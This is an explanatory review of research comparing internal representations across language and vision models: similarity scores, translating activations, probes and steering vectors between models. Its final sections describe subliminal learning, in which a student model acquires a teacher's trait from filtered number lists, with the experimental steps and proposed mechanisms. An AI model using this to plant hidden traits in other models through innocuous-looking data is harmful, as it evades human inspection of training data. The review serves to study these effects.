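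The researchers tested whether the neighbour score fell simply because the task gets harder with more items by comparing pairs of models that take the same kind of input. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest caption 59% to 62% of the time, and their agreement did not collapse as the collection grew to a million. Pairs of vision models scored lower, but their scores fell by at most half, while the score between image and text fell fiftyfold.

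Captions may contain too little information for a language model to match a vision model. For example, a language model can't compare two cars by their pose if neither caption mentions it. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to about 500 words for each image. Agreement rose but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They then ranked all pairs of photographs from most to least similar in each model and correlated the rankings. Vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the correlation that vision models reached with each other. Most of the agreement came from a few broad directions. With only the three strongest directions in each model, the correlation was 0.75, and adding all the rest lowered it to 0.55. Models of the same kind agreed on the remaining directions, so those directions were not noise.

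Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, many of them newer than the ones Huh and colleagues used. When they measured capability with reasoning and knowledge tests, agreement with vision models stopped rising among the strongest language models. Agreement still rose somewhat when they measured capability by text prediction or a common-sense test. The case for a single representation shared by vision and language is now considerably weaker than it looked in 2024.

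### Language models against language models

Whether two language models share a geometry is a separate question. An image and its caption contain different information, but two language models can read exactly the same text, and they have usually trained on much of the same text. They should therefore agree more, and they do. On Gemini's descriptions of the Wikipedia images, Koepke and colleagues found that language models' rankings of pairs by similarity correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 after calibration. On the short original captions, one pair of models from different families reached only 0.75.

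The test with large collections is less conclusive for language models than it first appears, because the two language models compared are both from the OpenLLaMA family. The vision test also included a pair of models trained with different methods. Testing two language models from different developers on a million texts would be more informative.

Wolfram and Schein (2025) made the broadest comparison across developers, in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They compared 24 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded every layer's activation at the last token of each text. For each pair of models, they then computed the neighbour score, with k = 10, between every layer of one and every layer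 of the other.

One of the texts was about a series of ice-climbing courses. Layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of its ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. The neighbours were unrelated to climbing and included a news item about a prosecutor in Sweden and a quiz about a baking programme. Many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma, the models shared six of ten neighbours, but none of Llama's ten neighbours at layer 30 were among its ten at layer 10.

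Layers at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way up, generally had more similar neighbourhoods across models than layers at different depths. Wolfram and Schein confirmed this for every pair of models with a test that accounts for adjacent layers being alike. The pattern also appeared when they compared only the nearest neighbour. Middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones.

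Neither of the problems Gröger and colleagues identified can explain this result. The neighbour score's chance level doesn't depend on width. Wolfram and Schein also compared the average score for layer pairs at matching depths with the average for all other pairs, rather than reporting the best of many pairs, and chance would affect both averages equally. The result is good evidence that language models from different developers go through a similar series of arrangements as they process a text.

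Agreement based on an easily detected feature, such as a final "follow us on Twitter", is weaker evidence that the models share an understanding of the text. Shuffling would not remove this agreement, because the feature is really in the texts. Wolfram and Schein found a similar effect with strings of random characters. Early and late layers of different models often agreed on a string's neighbours because they grouped strings that ended in the same few characters. However, the layers no longer matched by depth, so the matching by depth seen on ordinary text must depend on something that random strings lack.

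### What sixteen models show about reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that language models take in problems in similar ways but solve them differently. They studied 16 models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs formed by 14 of the models. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Untrained models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained ones. Usama and Chang concluded that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design and that training makes models less similar.

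These are raw CKA scores, computed on at most 800 items (n) from activations of roughly 1,500 to 5,000 numbers (d). If the activations spread evenly in all directions, the formula d / (n + d) gives a chance level between 0.66 and 0.86 at these sizes. Untrained models could therefore score close to 0.864 with no relationship at all. When Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, raw CKA rose with width and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. Usama and Chang subtracted the averages from their activations, but this does not remove the width effect.

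They also used the neighbour score, which gives a better test. With k = 5 and 800 items, the score expected by chance is 0.006. Untrained pairs still scored higher than trained pairs, at 0.592 against 0.435, and width can't explain this surprising result. A network with random weights can still group texts by surface features, such as shared tokens, and other random networks may easily produce the same groups. Training may replace these groups with ones based on content, which are less likely to match across networks. The lower score for trained pairs therefore doesn't show that training makes models understand text in more different ways. For comparisons between language models, untrained networks are a stricter baseline than shuffled items because they show how much similarity comes from the texts and the architecture alone.

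Another surprising result from Usama and Chang is that models resemble each other more on questions most of them get wrong than on questions most get right. The CKA was 0.897 for 201 hard questions and 0.830 for 224 easy ones. With so few questions, the chance level for evenly spread activations would be around 0.9, so neither score is much use as a measure of how similar the models are. The difference between the scores is more credible, because the two groups are nearly the same size and the neighbour score is also higher for the hard questions (0.645 versus 0.584). In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. The score of 0.912 for the five questions that all 14 models answered correctly is uninformative, because almost any two wide models will look alike on five questions.

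Width is a less obvious explanation for the drop from 0.875 to 0.274. A model's layers all have the same width, and the questions did not change, so the simple formula predicts the same chance level before and after the split. The second figure is so low that chance in the later layers must be far below the 0.66 to 0.86 the formula gives, presumably because a few directions carry most of the variation there. If the earlier layers spread their variation over more directions, part of the 0.875 is chance and the real drop is smaller.

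The drop also conflicts with other results. In a separate comparison, Usama and Chang themselves report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep ones, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.274 after the split. Wolfram and Schein found no such drop in late layers, although they used web text rather than questions. The main results for the split include only CKA, so they lack the check that supported the untrained baseline. Shuffling the questions separately for the layers before and after the split would show how much of each figure is due to chance. Finding out whether one model's later layers can use another's activations requires intervention tests.

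## Translating activations from one language model to another

To put one model's activation into another model, researchers have to convert it to the second model's coordinates. They do this with an alignment map, a function fitted to pairs of activations that the two models computed from the same texts. The map also lets them reuse a probe or steering vector built for a different model. It tests shared geometry more strictly than a similarity score does, because it predicts the second model's activation for each new text, and that prediction can be compared with the actual activation.

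### Fitting and testing a map

To translate activations from model A to model B, researchers run both models on the same texts and record an activation for each text from a chosen layer of each model. They often use the last token's activation, because it is the only one that can depend on the whole text. They subtract each model's average activation to remove any constant shift between the two spaces, then look for a matrix M that maps each activation h_A close to h_B, model B's activation for the same text.

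With fewer texts than numbers per activation, an unrestricted matrix can usually fit every pair perfectly, even if the pairs are meaningless. Many studies therefore use ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖M h_A − h_B‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where the sum runs over the texts and λ sets the penalty for large entries in M.

A Procrustes map is more restricted, since M has to be a rotation or reflection. To find the best one, we sum h_B h_Aᵀ over all texts to get a matrix C. Like any matrix, C can be split into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, written C = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is the stretch. Dropping Σ leaves the Procrustes map R = UVᵀ. If one model is wider than the other, R matches only as many directions as the narrower model has.

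Researchers test the map on texts they did not use to fit it. One common score is how often a text's mapped activation is closer to B's activation for the same text than to B's activation for any other text. Another is R², which compares the map's squared error with the squared error from always guessing B's average activation. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse.

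Translating activations also requires choosing which layers to pair. Most studies match layers at the same relative depth, which is consistent with Wolfram and Schein's findings. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead trained a small network to choose the layers. For each prompt, it builds each layer of B from a weighted mixture of A's layers. Across 42 ordered pairs of seven assistants, the weights mostly clustered around the same relative depth, but keeping only the top-weighted layer made the results worse. For models with the same number of layers, mapped activations were correctly matched to their true partners 83% of the time, compared with 73% when the researchers fixed one source layer per target layer. Poor translations may therefore result partly from a poor choice of layers.

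### Steering vectors and probes move differently

Suppose the forward map from A to B is h_B = M h_A + b. Adding a steering vector δ in model A changes the mapped activation to

M(h_A + δ) + b = (M h_A + b) + Mδ.

So the matching steering vector in B is Mδ, and the constant b cancels out.

A probe w is different because it turns an activation into a score, w·h_A. To get the same score from B's activation, you have to work out what A's activation would have been. That takes the reverse map, h_A = N h_B + c:

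w·h_A = w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant.

The matching probe in B is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map N, applied to w. The constant shifts every score equally, so it affects only where to put the cut-off. Similarly, converting metres to centimetres multiplies a length by 100 but divides a price per unit of length by 100.

Suppose the activation (x, y) in A appears as (4x, y) in B, and the vector (1, 1) serves as both a steering vector and a probe in A. In B, the steering vector becomes (4, 1), while the probe becomes (0.25, 1) to undo the stretch. The activation (1, −2) scores −1 in A. It appears in B as (4, −2), where the correct probe also gives −1. Translating the probe as if it were a steering vector would instead give 4 × 4 − 2 = 14, which has the wrong sign.

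The two rules agree when the map is a rotation R. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so N = Rᵀ and Nᵀ = R, and the rules multiply both probes and steering vectors by R.

In practice the reverse map is rarely an exact inverse, and it can't be one if the models have different widths. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the two directions separately. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted both maps together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back didn't recover the original. Another option is to keep the probe unchanged and map the other model's activations into the space the probe was trained on. Sudakov and colleagues did this with probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.66 to 0.69 on the mapped activations.

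### Starting in one model and finishing in another

Stitching tests a map between two models by using it to join them. The first layers of one model process the text, the map translates their activations, and the other model's remaining layers compute the output. If those layers can use the translated activations, the hybrid should predict text nearly as well as an intact model.

Chen and colleagues tried this with three pairs of models. The models in each pair came from the same family. The table gives the average prediction error per token, where lower is better. Assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give an error of about 10.8.

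| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every hybrid works, with far lower error than guessing. The researchers conclude that the smaller model is the bottleneck. That fits the GPT-2 hybrid that starts in the smaller model, which does about as well as that model alone. But the other five hybrids do worse than either of the models they combine, so the map must lose something that the later layers need. The hybrid that finishes in Gemma 2 9B has 0.92 more error than the intact 9B model, so it typically gives the correct token about 40% of the probability that the intact model does.

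The researchers also used the maps to move whole sets of features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. Every feature has one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activation. To translate a sparse autoencoder, the researchers applied the rule for probes to the detecting directions and the rule for steering vectors to the writing directions.

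A translated autoencoder described the larger model's activations better than a random one but worse than one trained on that model. It can only detect features in the part of the larger space that the smaller model's space maps onto. Still, in the Pythia pair, reaching a high standard took 30% to 50% less computation when training started from the translated autoencoder than when it started from scratch.

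Some kinds of feature transferred more reliably than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model change the content of sentences but keep their structure, so that a sentence about buying fruit became one about fostering pets. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic if it was not. They then checked how closely each feature's contribution to next-token prediction matched in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly, a difference that a map's average score can obscure.

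### Concepts defined by their effect on the output

Chen and colleagues used pairs of closely related models trained on the same data. Murphy and Brostow compared 23 base models from five families. They defined each word by the direction that most strongly makes the model output it, rather than by the activation the model has when it processes the word as input.

To find this direction, imagine nudging an activation in a middle layer and recording how the last layer's activation responds. The Jacobian is the table of these responses to small nudges. Murphy and Brostow averaged it over many texts and positions to get a matrix J. If u is the vector that the model uses to score a word at the end, then

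v = Jᵀu

is the direction in the middle layer that most increases the word's score, at that position or later ones. The effect of a nudge δ on the score is v·δ, so v changes between coordinate systems as a probe does, even though the researchers go on to use it for steering. The two uses fit together neatly only if the systems differ by a rotation, give or take a uniform change of scale.

The researchers first compared the arrangement of these directions for 1,456 words, using a version of CKA whose chance level is zero. The average score between models from different families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The scoring vectors u alone scored 0.64, so some of the similarity does not depend on the layers. With trained scoring vectors but untrained layers, the score was 0.57, so training the layers adds to the agreement. After the researchers removed what two measures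 of word co-occurrence could explain, the late-layer score was 0.72.

To test steering, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, then used it to move the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they measured each moved direction's side effects on 2,499 other words and compared them with those of the receiving model's own direction for the same word. The rank correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted to shuffled words scored zero or less.

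The rotation thus achieved 92% of the best linear map's score, not 92% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, which would score 1 by definition. The models also differ more than the transfer scores suggest. When each model was steered with its own direction for a word, the side effects in the two models correlated at only about 0.45.

Most of the gap between the rotation and the linear map came from differences in how widely the two models' directions spread along each axis. When the researchers evened out the spread in A, rotated, and then applied the spread from B, they scored 0.84 and 0.77, nearly matching the linear map. The result also does not depend much on defining words by their effects. With ordinary word activations, a rotation scored 0.81 and a linear map 0.89.

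Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had trained on pictures and category labels and had never processed text. In all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, directions moved either way had the intended effect on average, but the effect was only 20% to 23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own directions. This is evidence that the models share some structure, though they are far from interchangeable.

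It is still unclear why a rotation works so well. Normalisation fixes the angles within each model, but it does not force two models to have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models learn the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world. Their main tests cover base models and single-token words, so they do not show how well more complex concepts would transfer or how post-training would affect the result.

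### How context moves a concept

The activation for a word also depends on the text around it. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how context shifts a word's activation in 23 base models from six families. They put each of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge. The displacement is the word's activation in one of these prompts minus its activation in the neutral one.

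A prompt moved different words in different ways, and the leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in displacements. A single steering vector therefore can't fully reproduce the prompt's effect. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report the details, words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and concrete words tended to move in more uniform directions than abstract ones. These correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

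To test whether models share this pattern, the researchers predicted how a word would move in model B without fitting any map:

predicted d_B(w) = Σ s_A(w, j) d_B(j) / Σ |s_A(w, j)|.

Here d_B(j) is the displacement of a known word j in model B, and s_A(w, j) is the cosine similarity between the displacements of w and j in model A. For example, if "violin" and "cello" have similar displacements in A, then the prediction for "violin" in B gives a large weight to the displacement of "cello" in B. The formula uses only the similarities from model A, not its coordinates.

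With Qwen2.5-7B as model A, the method predicted displacements in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B better than chance at all three depths tested. This held for both how far words moved and how their direction differed from the average. Shuffling the similarities brought the scores close to zero. This is good evidence that the models share some relations between displacements, but beating a shuffled baseline is a fairly weak test.

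Hu and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on a broad knowledge test had displacements more similar to those of Qwen2.5-32B. This similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with test scores and 0.31 with model size. However, five of the 16 models compared were smaller members of the Qwen2.5 family, which makes it harder to tell whether the similarity comes from capability or shared training.

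All these methods depend on knowing which items correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated without that information between text embeddings, which are single vectors that specialised models produce to summarise whole texts. They trained a translator on two unmatched collections of embeddings, so that translated vectors would look like genuine ones from the other model and translating them back would return the original. The translations came out close to the vectors that the other model produces for the same texts, so the arrangement of the points alone must contain enough information to match them up. However, developers usually train embedding models to put similar texts near each other, which a language model's layers are not trained to do. The translator was also a neural network that could bend the space as well as rotate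 it.

### Maps that fail on new kinds of text

A map that does well on held-out texts can still fail on texts of another kind. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) fitted linear maps from five assistants to four smaller ones, making 20 pairs. It used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems.

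| Map fitted on | Average R² on TruthfulQA | Average R² on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.34 | −3.83 |
| GSM8K | −1.73 | 0.26 |

The maps failed on the other subject in all 20 pairs. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space.

That conclusion is stronger than the results support. An R² of −3.83 means that the squared error was 4.83 times what always guessing the average arithmetic activation would give. A map could score that badly while perfectly reproducing the arrangement of the arithmetic problems, if it shifted the whole arrangement by about 2.2 times its typical spread. Such a shift is plausible because each map's constant term came from the other subject. The researchers also fitted these maps on only 200 questions, which is too few to determine them well in most directions of a space with thousands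 of dimensions. Whatever the cause, the maps fail as they stand, but subtracting each model's average arithmetic activation before scoring would show how much of the failure is a simple shift.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that a rotation failed even within a subject, with an average R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA. They measured success differently from Murphy and Brostow, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Murphy and Brostow subtracted the averages before rotating, then compared the ranking of side effects. Armstrong and colleagues describe their rotation as lacking the linear map's shift and scaling, and both omissions lower R².

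A rotation can score much worse than a general linear map because it can't scale its predictions. Suppose two models' values have the same spread and correlate at 0.4. A linear map can shrink its predictions towards the average and get an R² of 0.16. A rotation can't, so it gets 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, although the underlying relation is the same. The negative score therefore rules out a close match by rotation alone, but not a partly shared shape.

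A translation with a poor R² can still be useful. Armstrong and colleagues took questions that the larger model had answered correctly and the smaller one had not, and blended the larger model's translated activation into the smaller model. On average, this corrected about 25% of the wrong answers on each test. That figure is probably too high, because it uses the best result for each pair of models from 128 combinations of layers and strengths. But the correction rate had almost no correlation with R² (−0.07), so a map's fit was a poor guide to how much its translations would help the smaller model.

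Vectors that steer a model's output language also transfer unevenly within a single family. Chen and colleagues made vectors that switch Gemma 2's replies from English to another European language, each computed as the average difference in activations between paired translations of European Parliament sentences. They moved these vectors between the 2B and 9B models and tried them on 163 prompts that didn't ask for the target language. The moved vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages and did almost nothing for others, with relatively few cases in between.

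Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. The researchers had fitted the maps on general web text, and a likely explanation is that this text had too few examples of the rarer languages for the maps to place them correctly. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred less well than those for language.

### Relatives and strangers

Maps generally work better within a model family. In Sudakov and colleagues' study, with layers matched by relative depth, maps from Llama 3.1 8B matched activations to their counterparts in smaller Llama models more than 90% of the time, compared with roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the time in Qwen and Gemma models. Among the exceptions, maps from Qwen2.5-3B worked about as well for the smallest Llama as for other Qwen models. Training the network to find its own mixture of layers helped most between families, which suggests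 that part of the family advantage comes from layers lining up more closely within a family.

Models in a family usually share a tokenizer, much of their training data and many design choices. Armstrong and colleagues note that Llama 3.2 1B, which was in the best-fitting pair in their study, was also trained partly to imitate larger Llama models. A good map between models in the same family is therefore weak evidence that unrelated models would develop the same geometry.

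Claims about token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any layer runs, have narrowed for this reason. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) first described a common geometry across language models in general, but the abstract of a later version limits the claim to models of the same family. Murphy and Brostow's CKA of 0.64 does indicate some agreement between families in the vectors that score output words at the end of the model.

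Transfer between families can still work well for a particular purpose. For example, Sadeghi and Becker's probes kept most of their accuracy when moved between assistants from different families. A probe requires the map to be accurate along only one direction, whereas matching a whole activation to its counterpart in the other model depends on many directions.

### What a working map is evidence for

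Whenever a fitted map does much better than copying the activations unchanged, the models have different coordinates, however well the map works.

If a rotation accurately maps one model's activations onto another's, that is evidence that the distances and angles between activations are similar in both models. A good fit from a general linear map is weaker evidence of a shared geometry, because the map can stretch some directions more than others. It is enough to transfer a probe from one model to the other, but it doesn't show that the same inputs have neighbouring activations in both models.

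A successful rotation is evidence only about the layers, texts and concepts tested. Murphy and Brostow's rotations map activations for single English words from one base model to another. Testing whether a rotation could also map a direction for "this answer deserves a high mark" between two assistants post-trained by different companies would require new held-out examples.

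## What pre-training fixes through data, architecture and starting weights

Two models pre-trained separately can still have similar training text, a similar architecture or the same random starting weights. Similar text seems to be enough to give them similar neighbourhoods, even when the texts are in different languages. There is little evidence on the effect of architecture. Shared starting weights matter most when one model picks up another's traits from text unrelated to those traits, although recent experiments show that this can also happen between models with different starting weights.

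### Data: why different texts give similar neighbourhoods

An English model and a Polish model may have no training sentences in common, so it isn't obvious why they should arrange sentences alike. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that text has a hidden hierarchy. The upper levels hold what a sentence is about, which languages share, and the lower levels hold vocabulary and word order, which differ between languages.

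They built artificial languages in which each sentence starts as one symbol. Rules replace each symbol with two from the next level down, so after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have their own rules and symbols for the lower ones. To make a sentence and its translation, the researchers generated the upper levels once, then generated the lower levels separately in each language.

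An exact method for predicting the next token in such a language works upwards from the tokens so far, computing how likely each symbol is at each level, and then back down to the next token. If a network does one step per layer, its early layers handle symbols from one language, its middle layers reach the shared symbols, and its last layers return to one language's tokens. Translations should therefore have the most similar representations in the middle layers, though not identical ones, because the network still needs the lower-level information on the way down.

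Transformers trained on these languages behaved this way, and so did pairs of transformers each trained on only one of the two languages. Similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels. It also rose with the amount of training data. According to the theory, this is because a network learns the lowest rules first, and similar neighbourhoods can't form until it learns the shared ones.

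So a shared hierarchy is enough to produce similar neighbourhoods in separate models. The researchers built that hierarchy in, so the result doesn't show that English and Polish have one. But they also made a new prediction about ordinary language models. If each layer carries forward a lot of language-specific information from earlier layers, then after removing whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer, what remains should be more similar across languages. This held in most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo-3-7B, although these tests compared two languages inside one model, not separate models.

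Shared coordinates need more than a shared hierarchy. Doshi and colleagues trained single networks on both artificial languages and checked whether a probe fitted on one language worked on the other. The probe failed to transfer when no sentences mixed the languages, however much data they used, even though the neighbourhoods were similar. When some sentences contained phrases from the other language, the probe transferred, given enough data. When mixing was ten times rarer, the network needed about ten times as many sentences.

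### Models that each learned one language

Zhou and colleagues provide the closest test on natural text. Most of their single-language models come from the Goldfish family. They compared nine languages at training set sizes of 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' training text.

The average CKA between translated sentences rose with each increase in data. The step from 10 to 100 megabytes also enlarged the model, from 39 million parameters to 125 million. The other two steps changed only the data, so the rise in CKA on those steps is good evidence that data plays a part.

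In the largest tier, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.76 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences, so chance explains little of the match. Related languages matched better: CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 language pairs, similarity correlated at −0.64 with difference in syntax and at −0.43 with the models' prediction error. This agrees with the theory, if closer languages share more of the hierarchy. The theory fits the results on depth less well, because CKA hardly varied from layer to layer, although a rotation fitted between two models worked best in the middle layers.

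The researchers also compared a rotation with more flexible maps. A general linear map reproduced the second model's activations with less error, but the rotation put a sentence closest to its own translation 89% of the time, compared with 81% for the linear map.

In the patching test described earlier, a rotated activation for a country made its capital more probable. Zhou and colleagues had fitted the rotation on averages over whole sentences, then used it unchanged at a single word and for a new task. Between English and German, it also beat random vectors on six other kinds of fact, though three of these had too few examples for a clear result. The success rates for capitals are probably a little high, because the researchers chose the starting layer for each language that best separated the rotation from the controls.

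### Architecture: one success in three

Goldfish models all have the same design, which could explain some of their similarity. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared five models of about 1 billion parameters from different research groups, each for a different language. The average CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences. These models differ in many details, but all are transformers that process text from left to right.

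*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) covers Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B, which process text from left to right, and a part of FLAN-T5 that draws on the words both before and after each token.

Cárdenas Piepereit first tested which words each model groups together, using 12 pairs of words linked by topic and 12 pairs of near-synonyms that look nothing alike. Topically linked words were closer than chance at every layer tested in Qwen2 and Mistral, but only at the first and last layers in FLAN-T5. In Phi-3, the result was borderline in most layers. The near-synonyms were closer than chance at every layer only in Mistral, and in one layer of Phi-3 they were less similar than chance pairs. He concludes that, in three of the four models, the grouping reflects which words occur together in text more than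 it reflects shared meaning. This is plausible, but 12 pairs of each kind are too few to establish it.

He then trained a small network to translate middle-layer activations from one model to another. For each of 20 new questions, he checked whether the translated activation was closest to the receiving model's own activation for that question. This was true for 45% to 50% of questions when translating between left-to-right models, and for 5%, the chance rate, when translating from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5. The difference could be due to architecture, but FLAN-T5 was also trained differently, and the neighbour score did not clearly separate it from the other models.

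For the last test, he inserted the translated activation into the receiving model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and let it write 25 tokens. He counted a success if the text was closer to the original question than to the other 19.

| From | To | Successes with the right question's activation | With another question's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
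| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral 7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral 7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Even in the successes, the text was only loosely related to the original question. An activation for a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle, and one about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about animals' legs. Cárdenas Piepereit claims only that an activation pattern can have a measurable effect in another model, not that its meaning transfers. He says the effect depends on architecture and calls the one positive result modest. That result only just passes the usual significance threshold, and the 30 trials are ten questions with three random seeds each.

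"Architecture-dependent" may be too specific a label, because Phi-3 and Mistral have broadly the same design. They also differ in size and post-training, and the choice of layer may have suited one better than the other. The method may also have contributed to the failures with Mistral. Cárdenas Piepereit changed activations at one layer on the last token, and later computation tends to suppress such a change. To avoid this suppression, Zhou and colleagues replaced activations across many layers at the word for the country. Cárdenas Piepereit's failures are therefore weak evidence that Mistral can't use another model's activations.

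### Starting weights: how numbers can carry a love of owls

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*.

1. A "teacher" model gets an instruction such as "You love owls" and continues lists of numbers.
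2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student now often says "owl". Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Their student chose cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires the teacher and student to share a base model.

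Their reason comes from how training changes weights, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version of the argument. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights and that the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how each output responds to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one training step to reduce this difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

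Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. So if the trait affects the outputs at all, the student's first step goes partly towards the teacher's weights, whatever the outputs are about.

In a made-up example, a model has two weights, a and b. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Giving the teacher a stronger preference for owls raises its b by 1, so its number output also rises by 1. Training a student with the same start to match that output raises its a and b by a half each, so its preference for owls also grows. If a student with a different start has a number output of a − b, training it to raise that output raises a and lowers b, so its preference for owls weakens.

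The argument covers only the first step, when the student is still at the shared start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the rest of training in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, and its training ignored three spare outputs. The student learned only to copy those three outputs on images of random noise. It could then classify real digits with 55% accuracy on average, where chance is 10%. During training, 78% of its steps pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition, and the average cosine with that direction was 0.0075. Removing that component from each step lowered accuracy to 10%, but the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before.

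Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment and also varied the starting weights. The student reached 75% accuracy when its starting weights matched the teacher's and 9.5% when they did not.

A student that shares its teacher's starting weights does not always pick up the teacher's traits. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students with the same starting weights to copy only the teachers' outputs on images of digits. Small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, picked up almost none of the confusion, while a narrow, fully connected network picked up about 41% of it. For a trait to transfer, the outputs that the student copies have to depend on the same weights as the trait.

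### The steering-vector account

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a simpler description, that the student learns a steering vector. They computed how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's average activation, and how training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the shift along the learned direction in a trained student removed more than half of the trait.

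Their account also suggests why a trait should rarely pass between different models. A steering vector for "cat" makes a model talk about cats, but it also has side effects on unrelated outputs such as numbers. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the side effects, which depend on the model. The researchers tested this by steering Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, each with its own vector for the same trait. Steering Qwen made it better at predicting its own trait-influenced numbers, while steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Mismatched axes can't explain this, since each vector was already in its own model's coordinates, so the same concept must have different side effects in the two models.

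Research on models that process both images and text gives the account some support. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that a constant component of the student's change explained much of the shift in its image representations towards the trait.

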